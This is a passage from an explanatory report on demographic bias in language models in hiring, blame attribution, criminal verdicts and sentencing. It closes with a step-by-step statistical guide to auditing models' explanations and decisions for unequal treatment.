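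They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For a single attribute, the edit is:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $v'$ is the edited one, and $u$ is a direction of length one. $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the averages are 6 for Black applicants and 2 for white applicants, so $b$ is 4. If one résumé had a value of 6.3 and another 1.8, the edit would change both values to 4. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still use the applicant's skills and experience.

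The researchers applied the edit to every token at every layer of four open-weight models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the directions came from separate scenarios unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.71 points for Gemma 3 12B. Moving activations to the midpoint mattered for the Gemma 3 models, because setting the race and gender components to zero left them unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

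An employer needs access to a model's internal workings to make this edit, so it can't edit a model it uses only through a company's website or programming interface. Karvonen and Marks also compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, and their prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. An earlier attempt by other researchers to edit out race removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

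The edit may also miss bias that comes from wording. Van Koevering and Field found that models store information about names and gendered phrasing in nearly the same places, so one edit might weaken both. But a model that assigns higher pay to an applicant described as "decisive" than to one described as "empathetic" may be responding to the adjectives rather than to gender. In that case, removing its representation of gender would leave the pay gap in place.

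## Law: blame, legal advice and sentencing

In law, whether an act is a crime, and which crime, can depend on its cause. Suppose a woman stabs her partner once during an argument and he dies. If the jurors attribute the stabbing to his attack on her, an external cause, they may acquit her on grounds of self-defence. They may convict her of manslaughter if they attribute it to a loss of temper, or of murder if they attribute it to a plan.

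Attribution matters at sentencing too, because it affects how likely the offender seems to reoffend, as in the probation reports that Bridges and Steen analysed. Remorse can suggest that the crime was a lapse rather than a sign of a lasting trait. Raj and colleagues' benchmark has no defendants, so it doesn't cover these judgments. Most other experiments on models in law have measured verdicts or sentences, and only a few have collected the models' reasons.

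### Blame in everyday disputes

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other party's gender (man or woman). Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault and gave a one-sentence reason.

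Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2 and 19.1 per cent of verdicts. In the table's last two columns, numbers below 1 mean lower odds that the model blames the narrator, and numbers above 1 mean higher odds.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Changes favouring women | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
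| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

Making the narrator a woman cut the odds of blame by 9 to 52 per cent. Making the other party a woman had a much larger effect, although the models were not judging her.

The share of verdicts that changed is weak evidence by itself that gender affects them. When Sharma and colleagues repeated some prompts five times, GPT-5 mini gave its most common verdict in only 90 to 93 per cent of runs, so two runs on identical text would disagree about 10 per cent of the time or more. That is roughly as often as the verdict changed with gender. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since nearly three-quarters of the changes in GPT-5 mini's verdicts favoured women.

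Changing one partner's gender also changes whether a couple is same-sex or different-sex, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. The effect of making the other party a woman shrank but remained significant for all four models, multiplying the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2.

### Odds and probability

A ninefold increase in the odds of blame is not a ninefold increase in its probability. The odds are the probability $p$ that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

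$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator in 14 per cent of posts when both people were men, and in 23 per cent when the other party was a woman. Multiplying the odds of blame by 9.2 would have raised the figure from 14 to 60 per cent. The starting odds are 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.163, and multiplying them by 9.2 gives 1.50, which is a probability of 1.50 / 2.50.

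The difference arises because 9.2 is an estimate for a single post, and posts vary greatly. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, GPT-5 mini has a less than 0.01 per cent chance of blaming the narrator of a typical post, so multiplying the odds by 9.2 still leaves almost no chance of blame. The chance changes much only for less clear-cut posts, where 10 per cent would become 51 per cent and 50 per cent would become 90 per cent. Across all posts with a male narrator, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.8.

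The estimate also depends on the method. A standard calculation for matched pairs divides the number of verdicts that changed towards blame by the number that changed away from it. For GPT-5 mini, that is 2,263 divided by 447, or about 5. The rise from 14 to 23 per cent is a better guide to how often the other party's gender would matter in practice.

### How the reasons changed

In one post, the narrator refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to be worth the cost. The partner enrolled and then quit. When the partner was a man, all four models excused the narrator and treated quitting as the boyfriend's own decision. When the partner was a woman, three models blamed the narrator. GPT-5 mini wrote that both were at fault, which counted as blame, and that he had tried to "effectively pressure her career decisions". The explanation for her quitting shifted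 partly from her choice to his behaviour, but no model cited her gender as a reason.

Sharma and colleagues didn't report how often the reasons changed in this way. For 15 per cent of the posts, they asked the models to rate the other party on several ten-point scales. On average, the models rated women 0.34 to 0.55 points lower than men for responsibility for the conflict, and 0.15 to 0.22 points lower for control over the situation. They also rated women higher for sympathy and for how reasonable their actions were.

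For GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen, verdicts were more likely to turn against the narrator when the other party's actions were rated as more reasonable if that person was a woman rather than a man. This fits the idea that a different explanation leads to a different verdict. But the ratings came from a separate prompt, so they can't show that the explanation caused the verdict.

The models' leniency towards women contrasts with how people write about women on social media. In *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, Shi and Morstatter (2026) extracted causes and effects from about six million English tweets posted on one day in 2022. Tweets that named a woman as the cause of something were more often negative than tweets that named a man. But a negative tone doesn't always imply blame, so the contrast is only suggestive.

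### From online disputes to legal advice

Posting on the forum is more like seeking legal advice than going to trial. One person tells her side and asks whether she is in the wrong, as a tenant might before deciding whether to sue her landlord. Nobody hears the other party, tests the evidence or applies a legal rule. Many of the disputes, such as one about a man who drops his used contact lenses on the floor, would never reach a court.

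Sharma and colleagues also kept only posts on which at least 70 per cent of the forum's votes agreed. Trials often involve less clear-cut cases, where the same change in odds would alter more verdicts. The results are therefore most relevant to mediation and to advice for people considering a claim, and they can't be used to predict how often gender would change a court's decision. Kearney and colleagues found that answers to explicitly legal questions also vary with signs of the user's identity, though in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment the direction of the gap depended on the cue.

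### Dialect and criminal verdicts

The best-known experiment on identity cues and criminal verdicts used models that are now several generations old. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or standard English. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of AAVE speakers and 62.1 per cent of standard English speakers. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder. The models chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7 per cent of AAVE speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers.

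The gap in convictions is 6.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about 11 per cent. The odds ratio is 1.34, which a reader could easily mistake for 34 per cent more convictions. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, explains in a sample report on sentencing that odds ratios normally exaggerate the relative difference when an outcome is common.

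The experiment shows that models associate dialect with guilt, but not how they would assess a full case, since no real court would convict someone on the basis of an unrelated tweet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when asked about them directly, yet associated AAVE speakers with negative traits. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had hidden the prejudice without removing it.

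Tests of newer models have measured how the models rate speakers, not whether they would convict them. All 19 models in Törnberg's experiment judged the same message angry more often when it was written in African American Vernacular English, by an average of 15 percentage points. Names had a far weaker effect. Eighteen of the models rated people with Black names as more aggressive than people with white names, but by only about 1 point on average. A model that reads anger into a defendant's dialect might blame a fight on his temper rather than on provocation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

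Dialect bias can get worse when a model compares two speakers. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gap in ratings between AAVE and standard English grew when the models saw both tweets together, as they might when comparing two witness statements. It also grew when the dialect was named. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar effect of naming the dialect, which suggests that explicit labels don't always make models answer more carefully.

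Dialect could matter in housing disputes as well. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found that ten models associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative traits than standard American English when judging people in housing contexts. Nigerian Pidgin had the most negative associations overall.

### Simulated sentences

In the largest sentencing experiment, reported in *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal cases from real judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender, wealth or education, or the judge's age. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Sixteen models proposed prison terms, and the researchers compared the terms for different versions of the same case.

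On average, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases. Hu and colleagues then tested whether the changes had a consistent direction. They checked 96 values of these details, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold about five would appear significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis showed significantly more of these significant effects than chance would explain. Wealth affected sentences in 10 of 13 models. Where the defendant's gender mattered, the models generally gave women more lenient sentences, and where rural registration mattered, it tended to lengthen the sentence.

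Research on human courts has found similar patterns, and the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also showed the most bias. The models may have learned some of this bias from court records, though sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely record, also affected some sentences. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, but most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason at length. The models' sentences also differed from the courts' by more than five years on average, so they would be poor substitutes for a judge even without the bias.

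A model can sentence offenders consistently and still be unfair. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports that the sentences GPT, Gemini and Claude gave two fictional offenders varied less than those given by 123 retired judges. But a model that added six months to every man's sentence could be just as consistent.

Hu and colleagues measured the length of sentences but not the reasons for them. There is also little evidence on case summaries, which could pass a biased explanation on to a judge. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that identity affected the decisions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but not their summaries, though it did not test legal files. No comparable experiment seems to have tested current models on bail or parole, where the risk of reoffending matters most.

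### Simulated juries and their reasons

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected both verdicts and reasons from newer models. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contested American criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case had one defendant who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They reached about 432,000 verdicts, with and without a statement from the defendant.

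The defendant's apology left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the verdict did change, it often became more severe, and 15 of the 20 models gave more severe verdicts on average after reading the apology. DeepSeek's models tended to treat remorse as a reason for leniency, while Grok tended to treat it as an admission of guilt.

Wu also scored how well each defendant's background matched the juror's politics. For most models, the statement helped more when the match was good, and some of the simulated jurors' reasons reflected this. One wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". Another, with politics opposed to the defendant's, complained that the defendant dwelt on his privilege instead of showing real remorse.

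These reasons are weaker evidence than they appear. Wu had each model check whether its verdict and reason agreed and generate a new decision if they didn't, so some of the agreement comes from the procedure. The two defendants in a case also differed in several ways and made different statements, so they were not a matched pair. Because the prompt gave each juror a political identity, the results show how models imitate partisan jurors rather than how the models judge by default.

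Wu argues that the models reproduce many findings about human juries. Harrington and Stillwell tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* and concluded that models can't yet faithfully reproduce jurors' reasoning. Both could be right, because a model may match a broad pattern, such as conservatives convicting more often, for reasons that real jurors would not give.

Some lawyers already use simulated juries to rehearse their arguments, according to Wu, but there is little other evidence from real legal practice. Hu and colleagues used real judgments, but no court used the models' sentences. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) examines a practical use of models in helping to analyse sentencing disparities for claims under California's Racial Justice Act. In that role, a model describes unequal treatment by human courts, so its performance is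 weak evidence of how it would judge a defendant itself.

### When the law requires personal circumstances to count

Two defendants who commit the same crime need not receive the same sentence. Many legal systems let a judge consider whether an offender acted under threat or is the only carer for young children. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded crimes for which the detail they changed could be legally relevant. For example, they did not count a difference based on occupation as bias in bribery cases, because a public official who takes a bribe abuses her position.

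A stronger test would vary the circumstance and the identity separately. These hypothetical figures are prison terms a model might propose for the same theft.

| Defendant | No dependants | Sole carer of two children |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 24 months | 20 months |
| Woman | 22 months | 14 months |

If the law treats caring for children as a reason for leniency, both carers should receive shorter sentences. But the model takes eight months off the woman's sentence and only four off the man's, although their children need them equally. The woman's extra four-month reduction is unjustified, and so is the two-month gap between the man and woman who have no dependants.

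This is hard to detect from court statistics. If more women than men are sole carers, women will receive shorter sentences on average, even from a judge who gives every sole carer the same reduction. The sample report in *MERCI Cards* warns against concluding from a disparity alone that race caused it.

When someone claims self-defence against a partner, a court can consider both people's actual size and any history of threats. Gender may provide some information about these circumstances. A woman may have more reason to fear a violent partner, for instance, because he is likely to be stronger. But a model that infers the facts from gender could wrongly reject self-defence from a small man whose partner had repeatedly attacked him.

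Ignoring personal circumstances would not solve the problem. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the conviction. According to another paper on the experiment, also called *Judge AI* (2026), sympathy did not affect GPT's decisions, while the human judges were more likely to uphold an unsympathetic defendant's conviction.

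GPT's indifference may help in an appeal that depends on precedent. But at sentencing, a model that did not account for the children in the example above could give the man and the woman the same sentence and still misapply the law to both.

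## How to audit explanations and decisions together

A school wants a language model to read students' files, explain their exam results and recommend who should join an advanced mathematics class. Checking only the explanations or only the recommendations could miss unequal treatment, so the auditor runs the same matched pairs through the model and collects both an explanation and a recommendation for each. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have combined all the steps below, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

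### Define the decision and the role of identity

The auditor should start by writing down the exact decision, who will read the explanation, and which facts may legitimately affect the decision or the explanation. For example, a student's gender is irrelevant to whether they get a place in the class, but a disability might be relevant if they should have had extra time in the exam and didn't get it. The auditor should then vary the circumstance and the identity separately, as with the sole carers in the sentencing example.

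In some settings, ignoring identity is a mistake. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,121 questions about race or gender that call for different treatment, for example because of a legal rule, and 698 that call for equal treatment. Each set has its own score, so a model can't do well on both by always ignoring identity or always responding to it.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale and Catolino, 2025) defines each test case by the purpose of the prompt, the surrounding conversation, the versions of the input, a fairness threshold and the technical settings. The auditor should set the threshold before seeing any results, because it is easy to call almost any gap small afterwards.

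The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Young and Matthews had planned to judge their fixes for triage by comparing the shares of women and men a model rated urgent. In a pilot with two models, the gap between those shares was already below their limit, so it couldn't show whether a fix had helped. They switched to flip rates and the direction of the flips before testing the other three models, and disclosed the change.

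### Build the cases

Each case needs one version that ends in success and one that ends in failure. In the school's files, the mark might be 91 in one and 38 in the other. Everything else stays the same, so it has to fit both results. A teacher's note calling the student gifted would look odd beside a 38 and would already explain a 91.

Real files are the best starting point, if the school has permission to use them and removes identifying details. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote requests for financial help by hand, after analysing 1.29 million real GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns to choose typical lengths and common reasons for needing money. Most cases should be borderline, because an outstanding student will probably get a place under any name. A few should state the cause of the result plainly, so the auditor can check whether the explanations are correct as well as equal.

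Every name must appear with every case equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report accidentally breaking this rule while testing five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they reworded the instructions for some of their hiring cases, their schedule paired Black names with weaker applications. Applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43, so the new wording seemed to have created a racial gap. Once every application had the same mix of names, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

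### Choose several cues, each with its own placebo

An audit needs more than one identity cue. In about a third of Tonneau and colleagues' race comparisons, a single cue pointed the opposite way from most cues. Small changes to a cue can also affect the result. Arcuschin and colleagues' program signalled gender by swapping pronouns, by changing a first name from Neil to Neila, and by adding "male" to a job title. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women in hiring by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the version.

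Each cue should appear where it would occur naturally. In the school's files, a name belongs at the top and pronouns in the teacher's notes. Dialect belongs only in the student's own writing, because a teacher's note in AAVE would be a cue about the teacher's identity, not the student's. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking each cue before drawing conclusions from it, by measuring how often the model infers the intended group, how the cue changes the length and style of the text, and what else it suggests, such as social class.

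A placebo is a change that should make no difference, and each type of cue needs its own. For a name, the placebo is another name from the same group. For an explicit label, it could be an irrelevant fact, such as a hobby. For dialect, it could be an informal rewrite in standard English, which helps distinguish the model's response to AAVE from its response to informality.

In their triage experiment, Young and Matthews ran a placebo test by replacing the patient's name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This changed DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency level in 9.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 12.0 per cent when they changed both the name and the gender. Most of the 12.0 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a gender effect. But the changes in the placebo test had no clear direction, whereas when the gender changed too, twice as many went against women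 as against men.

The placebo changed 18.5 per cent of Gemini-3-Flash's answers, more than the 11.7 per cent changed by the real swap of name and gender. Young and Matthews ran the placebo through a different online service from the original records, which may partly explain this odd result. An auditor should run every version through the same service with the same settings.

### Collect a decision, a cause and an explanation

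The auditor asks for three answers in separate conversations, so that none of them influences the others.

The prompt used to audit the decision should match the one the school will use, including whether the model sees one student at a time or several, because nobody can yet predict when the format will matter. In Lukk's experiment, 14 models gave slightly higher ratings to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones when they read one request at a time, but ranked Asian applicants slightly lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it.

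The model chooses a cause from effort, ability, task difficulty and luck, and the order of these options changes from run to run. An extra option, such as "the file does not show why", lets the model answer without inventing a cause. The auditor should report how often the model picks this option for each group, because it could pick it for Daniel but still guess at a cause for Aisha.

For the explanation, the model writes a few sentences about why the student got the mark. This is different from its reasons for the recommendation. "She should get a place because she scored 91" justifies the recommendation but doesn't explain the mark.

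If the school's finished product generates the explanation and the recommendation together, the auditor should test that format too. Asking a model for reasons can change its decision, as it did in the hiring and triage experiments.

### Measure the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the model's answer changes when the same input is repeated. Answers can change even at temperature zero, as Gemini's did in 2 of the 499 triage cases that Young and Matthews repeated. With so few changes, the true rate could be from about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, and other models may be much noisier.

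It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the rest bias, but this badly understates the effect. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model offers Daniel a place and $p_B$ the probability that it offers Aisha one. If the runs are independent, the probability that the two decisions differ is:

$$\text{flip rate} = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

Two runs on Daniel's file differ with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$, and two runs on Aisha's differ with probability $2p_B(1-p_B)$. The flip rate exceeds the average of these two noise floors by exactly $(p_A - p_B)^2$.

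Suppose Daniel gets a place 90 per cent of the time and Aisha 80 per cent. The flip rate is 26 per cent. The noise floors are 18 per cent for Daniel and 32 per cent for Aisha, an average of 25 per cent. Aisha's disadvantage of 10 percentage points therefore puts the flip rate only 1 point above the average noise floor. To measure the disadvantage, the auditor should run each version perhaps ten or twenty times and compare how often each student gets a place.

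The noise floor is highest when the model is undecided. If the probability of a yes is 50 per cent, half of all repeated pairs disagree, while at 99 per cent about 2 per cent do. An auditor who measures noise on easy cases and bias on borderline ones will therefore mistake some of the noise for bias.

### Code the free-text explanations

Raters should not know whom an explanation describes. Before they see it, the auditor replaces names, pronouns and group labels with neutral words such as "the student". Other details may still reveal the person's group, so the auditor should also ask raters to guess it. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

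Raters then look for a cause. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 42,000 short texts, built for the study, in which people explain events in their lives. Under its guidelines, a cause must be explicit and come before the event. Statements that only justify the event or describe what happened next don't count, and a text that gives no cause goes into a neutral category. If an explanation gives two causes, such as hard work and an easy exam, raters should code each one.

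Zhou and colleagues rate causes from 1 to 5 on whether they are internal or external and whether they are stable or temporary. Their third scale measures how many areas of life the cause affects. To cover Weiner's dimensions, an auditor would replace it with a scale for controllability, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* defines as whether the person could have acted otherwise. For Aisha's mark of 91, the guide might look like this.

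| Dimension | Question for the rater | Example of a 1 | Example of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locus | Does the cause lie in the student or the situation? | "A gift for mathematics" | "The exam was easy" |
| Stability | Will the cause still be there next time? | "A gift for mathematics" | "The right questions came up" |
| Controllability | Could the student have acted otherwise? | "Practised every evening" | "The right questions came up" |

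At least two people should rate a sample independently. Three experts labelled 1,000 of Zhou and colleagues' texts, and their majority verdict matched the existing labels 91.1 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.89 after correcting for chance. An auditor should report this measure and also how well the experts agreed with one another, which it doesn't show.

A large audit may produce too many explanations for people to read, so a model may have to rate most of them. Zhou and colleagues tested how accurately several models could do this, first with only instructions and then with three worked examples. The last row shows BERT, a small, older model that they trained on the labelled texts.

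| Rater | Internal or external, no examples | With three examples | Stable or temporary, no examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 92% | 88% | 96% |
| BERT, after training | 97% | – | 97% | – |

Three examples made a large difference, especially for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may need less help. But the task was easier than a real audit, because Llama 3.3 had written each explanation to show one particular style, while a real school report may mix several causes in a sentence.

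A model can be an accurate rater overall and still be unfair. Suppose every explanation in an audit is internal, and the rater misreads 12 per cent of those about girls as external but only 4 per cent of those about boys. With equal numbers of each, it would be 92 per cent accurate overall, yet it would show a gap of 8 percentage points where none exists. The auditor can check for this by giving the rater the same explanation with the original names, with the names swapped, and with no names.

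The rater should also come from a different company than the model under test. Zhou and colleagues compared three models' scores with people's on a related task, scoring how well a text had been rewritten to give a healthier explanation. The correlations were 0.95 for Llama, 0.90 for Claude and 0.83 for a small Qwen model, so the choice of rater affected the scores somewhat. People can review the cases on which the rater is unsure. Zhou and colleagues sent a text to experts if a model's two most likely categories were less than 0.2 apart in probability, as they were for about 30 per cent of the collection.

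### Compare credit and blame

The forced-choice answers give an internal–external score, d, for each success and each failure. A model is favourable to someone if it attributes her successes to her and her failures to circumstances. The difference between the two scores measures this:

$$F = d_{\text{success}} - d_{\text{failure}}$$

| Group | d for success | d for failure | Favourability, F |
|---|---|---|---|
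| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The gap in favourability is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Half of it comes from group A getting more credit for success and half from group B getting more blame for failure. A model that explains everyone's results the same way has a gap of zero whatever its general style, so this comparison measures unequal treatment directly, unlike the benchmark's tests against zero.

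However, a favourability gap of zero doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If group B scored 0.40 for success and −0.10 for failure, its favourability would be 0.50, the same as group A's. The model would still give group B less credit and less blame, much as the models tested by Raj and colleagues did for East Asian people. The auditor should therefore also report the gaps for success and failure separately.

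The score also treats effort and ability as the same. A second score, based on stability, can separate them:

$$s = (p_{\text{ability}} + p_{\text{difficulty}}) - (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

In the earlier exam example, the model mostly credited Daniel's talent and Aisha's hard work. Both had a d of 0.50, but Daniel's stability score was 0.50 and Aisha's was −0.40.

The next step is to estimate how precisely the audit measures the gap. An audit with 50 cases, ten pairs of names and five runs of each produces 2,500 comparisons, but they are not independent. If one case happens to favour group A, it will do so in all 50 of its comparisons. The auditor should first average the comparisons within each case, then see how much the 50 averages vary.

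Suppose the average gap is 0.40 and the standard deviation across 50 cases is 0.50. The standard error is 0.50 / √50, or about 0.07, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. If the individual comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.60 and the auditor treated them all as independent, the interval would run from 0.38 to 0.42, which is far too narrow.

A common way to handle this is the cluster bootstrap, which Gao and colleagues used for their hiring decisions. They had 6,006 job postings with four pairs of applicants each. They drew 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this process to get 2,000 results, and the middle 95 per cent formed the interval. The names need a similar check, since a few unusual ones can produce a gap by themselves. An auditor can leave out each name in turn and see whether the result holds.

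### Test the decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, McNemar's test compares the flips in each direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo offered an interview only to the white-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only to the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap and the test statistic are:

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\% \qquad\qquad \frac{(953-443)^2}{953+443} = \frac{260{,}100}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

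Gao and colleagues subtracted 1 from the difference before squaring it, and this small correction also gives about 186. That is far above the threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same job posting are not. The cluster bootstrap allows for this and gives an interval from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

The table compares these results with an invented model that changes just as many decisions, but equally often in each direction.

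| Model | Only the white name selected | Only the Black name selected | Flip rate | Gap | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points | 186 |
| Invented model | 698 | 698 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |

The hypothetical model may be changing its answers at random, or it may favour white applicants for some jobs and Black applicants for others, which would be discrimination in both sets of jobs. Repeated runs can separate these possibilities, because a real preference, unlike random variation, will mostly favour the same group for the same job each time.

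Splitting the results by type of case also helps. Overall, Young and Matthews found 1.34 flips against women for every flip against men with Gemini-3-Flash, but the ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over. An audit of younger patients alone would have missed the bias against older women.

When a model gives scores instead of decisions, the effect of a small shift in scores depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, but group A averages 72 and group B averages 70. With a cut-off of 70, 58 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B get a place. With a cut-off of 85, 9.7 per cent of group A and 6.7 per cent of group B do. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, falls from 0.86 to 0.69 even though the scores are the same. An auditor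 should apply the cut-off that the school will use, and also try stricter ones in case it has fewer places next year.

### Plan for enough cases and too many tests

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the flip rate and on the smallest gap worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 per cent level, a rough formula is:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times \text{flip rate}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

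At GPT-3.5 Turbo's flip rate of 5.8 per cent, an audit needs about 1,140 independent pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, and about 4,550 to detect a gap of 1 point. A real audit needs more, because several pairs from the same case provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

Starting with a small sample can save money. Arcuschin and colleagues began with about 200 applications and doubled the sample at each stage. They dropped a feature if it had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching significance, and required very strong evidence to stop early with a positive result. This cut the number of requests by about a third. Without strict rules like these, checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one would produce many false positives.

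The more tests an audit runs, the more false positives it is likely to produce. Testing five models with four cues and three measures takes 60 tests, and at a 5 per cent threshold about three would be significant even if the models were perfectly fair. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so their threshold became 0.0036. Two race gaps, with p-values of 0.019 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, therefore no longer counted as significant.

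The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, with the rest above 0.05, the first three thresholds are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so all three results count as significant. Only the first would count under Bonferroni. With either method, it helps to name one main comparison for explanations and one for decisions in advance.

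A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a model is fair, because the audit may have been too small to detect a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their ranking data to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. They also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than some limit. For hiring, they set the limit at 0.090 points on the five-point scale, the advantage Lukk found for Black applicants. Their estimate was 0.047, and the data ruled out anything above 0.084. They could therefore conclude that any advantage in hiring was smaller than Lukk's, which is more informative than "no significant difference".

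### When explanations and decisions disagree

If the decisions differ between groups but the explanations don't, the auditor should first check whether the measure of explanations was too coarse. Attributing Daniel's mark to talent and Aisha's to hard work gives the same internal–external score, because both causes are internal. If the stability scores and the free text match as well, identity is probably affecting the decision in a way that the explanation of the mark doesn't show. The stated reasons for the recommendation are then worth reading, although they may not show it either.

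If the explanations differ but the decisions are equal, the decisions may only have been too easy. When the model offers a place to 98 per cent of students, the groups' offer rates can't differ much. The auditor can repeat the test with harder cases or fewer places. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, a race gap that had disappeared came back when the model could accept only the top 10 per cent.

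Even if the decisions stay equal, the explanations can matter later, because models respond strongly to stated causes. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between people who needed help. People who blamed an outside cause, such as losing a job after months of weak sales, received $469 more on average than people who blamed their own choice, such as quitting. The average difference between white applicants and other racial groups was at most $121 in any test. These results are a good reason to treat an explanation such as "she was lucky" as more than a matter of style. However, the applicants stated the causes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a cause written by another model.

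Explanations and decisions can also favor different students, for example if the model calls Aisha lucky but offers her a place more often than Daniel. Averaging the two results into one fairness score would hide both problems. If the explanations and decisions favor the same student, the explanation may be driving the decision. The auditor can test this by swapping the students' explanations, as described earlier.

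### Report each cue and retest after changes

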